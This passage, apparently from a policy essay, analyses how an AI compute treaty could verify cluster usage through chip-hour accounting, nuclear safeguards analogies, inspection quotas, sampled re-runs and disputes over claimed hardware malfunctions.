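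The length of the accounting period also matters, because all 16,384 H100s together could complete 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 43 hours, while a quarterly account might not reveal the run until three months later. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that finding a prohibited run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A verifier would therefore need daily accounts to catch a short, concentrated violation and accounts covering longer periods to catch a slow one.

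### Why research is harder to check than one large run

One percent of the cluster's 16,384 H100s is 164 chips. With σ at 1%, a quarter in which 164 chips did only hidden work would look much like an ordinary quarter. The treaty draft would allow no more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, at an unmonitored site, so the monitored cluster could hide about ten times that much computing power.

Over the quarter, those 164 chips could complete about 500 small experiments of 10<sup>21</sup> operations each. The smallest diversion the verifier would reliably detect corresponds to 539 chips, which could complete more than 1,600 such experiments.

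A ban on large runs gives the verifier a minimum amount to look for. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations needs about 700,000 H100-hours, or 2% of the cluster's capacity for the quarter, and an operator that uses much less hasn't broken the rule. A ban on research gives no such minimum, because the operator can fit hidden experiments into gaps between other jobs, spread them over several clusters, and stop whenever it has learned enough. Each experiment would also be well below 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the draft begins to require approval for training.

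Limits on compute would still have allowed much of the research behind current models. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, the source of Scher's figures on small experiments. Barnett found that a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could still have allowed half of them, but also that the compute needed for innovations that use significant resources doubles each year. If this continues, some later innovations will be easier to detect.

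Progress in algorithms makes the verifier's job harder because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. The treaty draft cites an estimate that this compute falls to a third each year. To keep the same capability detectable on the same cluster, the verifier would have to reduce a σ of 1% to 0.33% after one year and 0.11% after two. Better records could provide some of this reduction, but probably not every year.

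The draft relies mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to enforce its research ban, and doesn't depend on chip accounting. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods from an agreed list. A new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research, even if the experiments were too small to affect any residual. This check works only if the operator uses the new method in a run that inspectors see. Interviews may become less useful if AI systems do more of the research, as Scher expects, because fewer people would know about it.

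### What nuclear accountancy offers

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar accounting problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from nuclear energy to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how countries declare all their nuclear material and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, surveillance and reviews of each plant's layout.

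A plant reports the type, quantity, form and location of its material in a physical inventory listing, which the IAEA uses to evaluate the plant's material balance (Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, gives a detailed account). The quantity that corresponds to the residual is called material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{closing stock}$$

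Each term's measurement error contributes to the standard error of MUF. Inspectors compare MUF with this standard error, much as a verifier would compare a residual with σ. They also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA calls this threshold a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

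If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, the standard error for the year is 80 kilograms. The smallest loss that inspectors would detect 95% of the time is then 263 kilograms, or about 33 significant quantities. Material accounting alone therefore wouldn't be enough at a large plant, which is one reason to combine it with surveillance.

More frequent accounts help, but a patient diverter can respond by taking a little at a time. If the plant draws up its balance each month, the standard error is about 6.7 kilograms. Someone who removes 8 kilograms every month would have only a one-in-three chance of setting off the alarm in any given month, and would have 96 kilograms after a year. If each month's error is independent, the errors partly cancel and the standard error for the year is only 23 kilograms, so inspectors who add up the year's accounts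 would detect the loss 99% of the time. But if the same faulty scale causes the same percentage error every month, the standard error for the year is 80 kilograms and the chance of detection is still only a third.

A verifier of AI clusters would face the same difficulty. Random failures partly cancel over a year, but errors from a meter that always reads high or from a wrong value for MFU do not. A verifier who adds up accounts also needs a test designed for repeated use, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues use such a test to combine evidence from many short power recordings while keeping the overall false-alarm rate fixed.

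The biggest difference between the two cases is what inspectors can do after an alarm. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by measuring a plant's whole inventory again, although this is slow and expensive. A verifier can recount the chips in a data center, but it can't recount the hours those chips have already worked. Krawec suggests that operators could submit hardware inventories modeled on the IAEA's listings, which would confirm a cluster's capacity without showing how the operator used it. (She considers even these unlikely in the short term because they need a central authority that can demand them.)

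Chip-hours also differ from plutonium in two other ways:

- Plutonium doesn't disappear in normal operation, so an honest plant's MUF should average close to zero, apart from measurement errors and material left in pipes or waste. An honest cluster really does lose chip-hours, and the average loss varies greatly between operators.
- The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous advance in AI requires, and the amount probably falls as algorithms improve.

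Baker reports that an early version of the IAEA's nuclear monitoring system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. The weapons programs involved were all discovered or ended before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. Similarly, perfect accounts from every declared AI cluster would not show whether a hidden one exists.

### How many inspections are enough?

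In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections at the sites of suspicious events. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than results from seismology. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

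The same choice would arise for AI clusters. With 200 clusters, quarterly accounts and a 5% false alarm rate per account, honest operators would set off about 40 alarms a year. If one real violation set off a 41st alarm and the verifier picked alarms to inspect at random, it would have a 17% chance of reaching the violation with seven inspections and a 7% chance with three.

The parties could instead raise the alarm level until honest alarms matched the number of inspections. With the normal distribution and σ = 1% again, seven honest alarms a year would require *z* = 2.4, and the smallest reliably detectable diversion at a 16,384-GPU cluster would be 1.42 million GPU-hours. For three a year, *z* would be 2.7 and the diversion 1.53 million. In this example, going from three inspections to seven lowers the detectable diversion by only about 7%. The value of σ matters far more, but the parties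 could easily spend longer arguing about the number of inspections.

People can also exploit technical uncertainty for political ends. One concern in the test-ban debate was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to Daley, opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters could stress how difficult it would be in practice. Both sides could use the worst-case limits for power meters in the same way. An opponent could cite the highest β, 1.16, to argue that meters are useless, and a supporter could cite the lowest, 0.059, without mentioning the conditions it depends on. Daley suggests that the parties agree on the threats in advance and have independent groups repeat the tests, which would at least make it harder to change the standard later.

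### From an alarm to an investigation

Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, from mild to severe. The mildest is to ask for clarification. Past arms-control agreements had permanent commissions where experts from both sides could discuss unclear findings, and an AI agreement could have one too. Many alarms with innocent causes, such as an operator leaving a test log out of its declaration, should end at this stage. The verifier should set a short deadline for the reply, so the operator has less time to invent a log.

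If the answer isn't convincing, the verifier can investigate the building, project or group of chips where the unexplained hours occurred. It can assign more analysts, interview more people and check a larger sample of records. These investigations also take up the operator's time, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

Re-running sampled work is especially useful at this stage. Suppose 1% of a cluster's GPU-hours went to a hidden project and the operator falsified the job records for those hours. If the verifier picks 300 GPU-hours at random and re-runs the declared work for each, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one falsified hour. To have the same chance of finding a single 700 GPU-hour experiment among a quarter's 35 million GPU-hours, it would have to re-run about 150,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the cluster's capacity.

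Sampling doesn't remove the noise floor. Some honest hours can't be reproduced, because a log is missing or a chip was faulty. If 0.8% of hours are like this, a sample of 300 will include two or three of them on average, compared with five or six irreproducible hours if a hidden project takes up another 1%. The verifier would need a bigger sample to tell the two cases apart.

Operators would also have to keep code, checkpoints and samples of data for at least the accounting period plus the time an investigation takes. To protect confidential data, Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could store it for only a short time, perhaps days, if no discrepancy has appeared. With quarterly accounting, the data needed to re-run the work would then be gone before an alarm was raised.

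Stronger measures expose more of the operator's secrets. Compliance tests might normally output only "yes" or "no", but the two sides could agree to let them reveal more. The two sides could also let more people read the operator's code, starting with the operator's own employees and ending with the verifier.

In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips. This would stop any violation still under way on those chips, but a one-week pause of 16,384 GPUs would lose 2.8 million GPU-hours, worth about $4 million to $8 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. The lost compute is more than twice the smallest diversion that the alarm can reliably detect, so a pause makes little sense as a response to an ordinary alarm.

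An agreement also has to settle who can order these steps. Under the treaty draft, an Executive Council approves special inspections. The Council at first consists of the United States and China, and it requires consensus for proactive decisions. If approving an inspection counts as such a decision, either country could block an inspection of its own clusters. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

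### When "it was a malfunction" is the explanation

Some investigations will end with the operator blaming a fault that nobody can confirm. If the verifier always accepts malfunction as an explanation, a dishonest operator has little to fear from being noticed, but if it treats every fault as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes this dilemma, recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which false alarms are typical. It also recommends that both sides agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that always ends by attributing the problem to a technical error or to malice, but doesn't specify what the investigations would involve.

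Cankaya also proposes that the two sides agree on how often the verifier's computer may return a wrong answer before this becomes suspicious. In his design, computers belonging to each side check the same evidence, and a result leaves the data center only if they agree. The verifier's computer could therefore leak a small piece of secret information by deliberately returning a wrong answer to block a result.

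A budget for ordinary chip failures would be easier to abuse. At Llama 3's failure rate, a 16,384-GPU cluster would average about 698 interruptions per quarter, with a standard deviation of 26 if they are independent. Honest operators would exceed a limit of about 741 in 5% of quarters. An operator with an average quarter could invent 43 failures and stay within that limit. If each one appeared to stop the whole cluster for 14 minutes, the operator would gain about 164,000 GPU-hours, enough for more than 230 small experiments. The verifier should therefore use the budget only to decide when to start a full investigation, and should still check some failures at random when the total is normal.

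Comparing the cluster with similar ones wouldn't be conclusive. One of Meta's RSC-1 and RSC-2 clusters had nearly three times the failures of the other, so a verifier that treated a difference of that size as proof of cheating would have accused Meta. Comparisons are more useful when the operator names a specific cause. If it blames a driver bug, for instance, other clusters with the same driver and similar workloads should have had the same problem.

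Failed parts are better evidence, but many faults don't leave a failed part behind. A broken GPU doesn't show how long the job was stopped or what the other 16,383 GPUs were doing. An operator could also save broken parts to use as excuses later. To explain a stop, the part would have to match an error message, a repair ticket and a drop in power at the same time.

That drop in power may be the most useful evidence, because it lets the verifier rule out substantial hidden work on the waiting GPUs without knowing what broke. This fails if the operator fills pauses with dummy calculations. The cause matters mainly for hours when the chips were busy, such as those spent on repeated steps and hardware tests. The verifier can check repeated steps by running them again, so the hours spent on hardware tests are the hardest to explain.

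Even so, some busy hours will never have a confirmed cause. The agreement could impose a small penalty for them without accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter operators from a series of ambiguous violations. For example, an operator could be required to leave chips idle for as many GPU-hours as it failed to explain. In the central estimate, with job records and only busy chips counted, that would be roughly 45,000 GPU-hours per quarter, or less than three hours for the whole cluster.

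An honest operator could tolerate this idle time, and it would have a reason to improve its test logs. A dishonest one might also accept it in exchange for about 60 small experiments, since it would keep what it learned. The idle time would therefore have to increase if unexplained busy hours kept recurring, and the verifier would need to inspect later tests in person.

The evidence that settles these disputes is also sensitive. Daley points out that records of outages and available chips may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. An operator could therefore have an honest reason to withhold the repair history that would clear it. Before the first alarm, the two sides would have to agree on which fault records the verifier may see and where it may read them.
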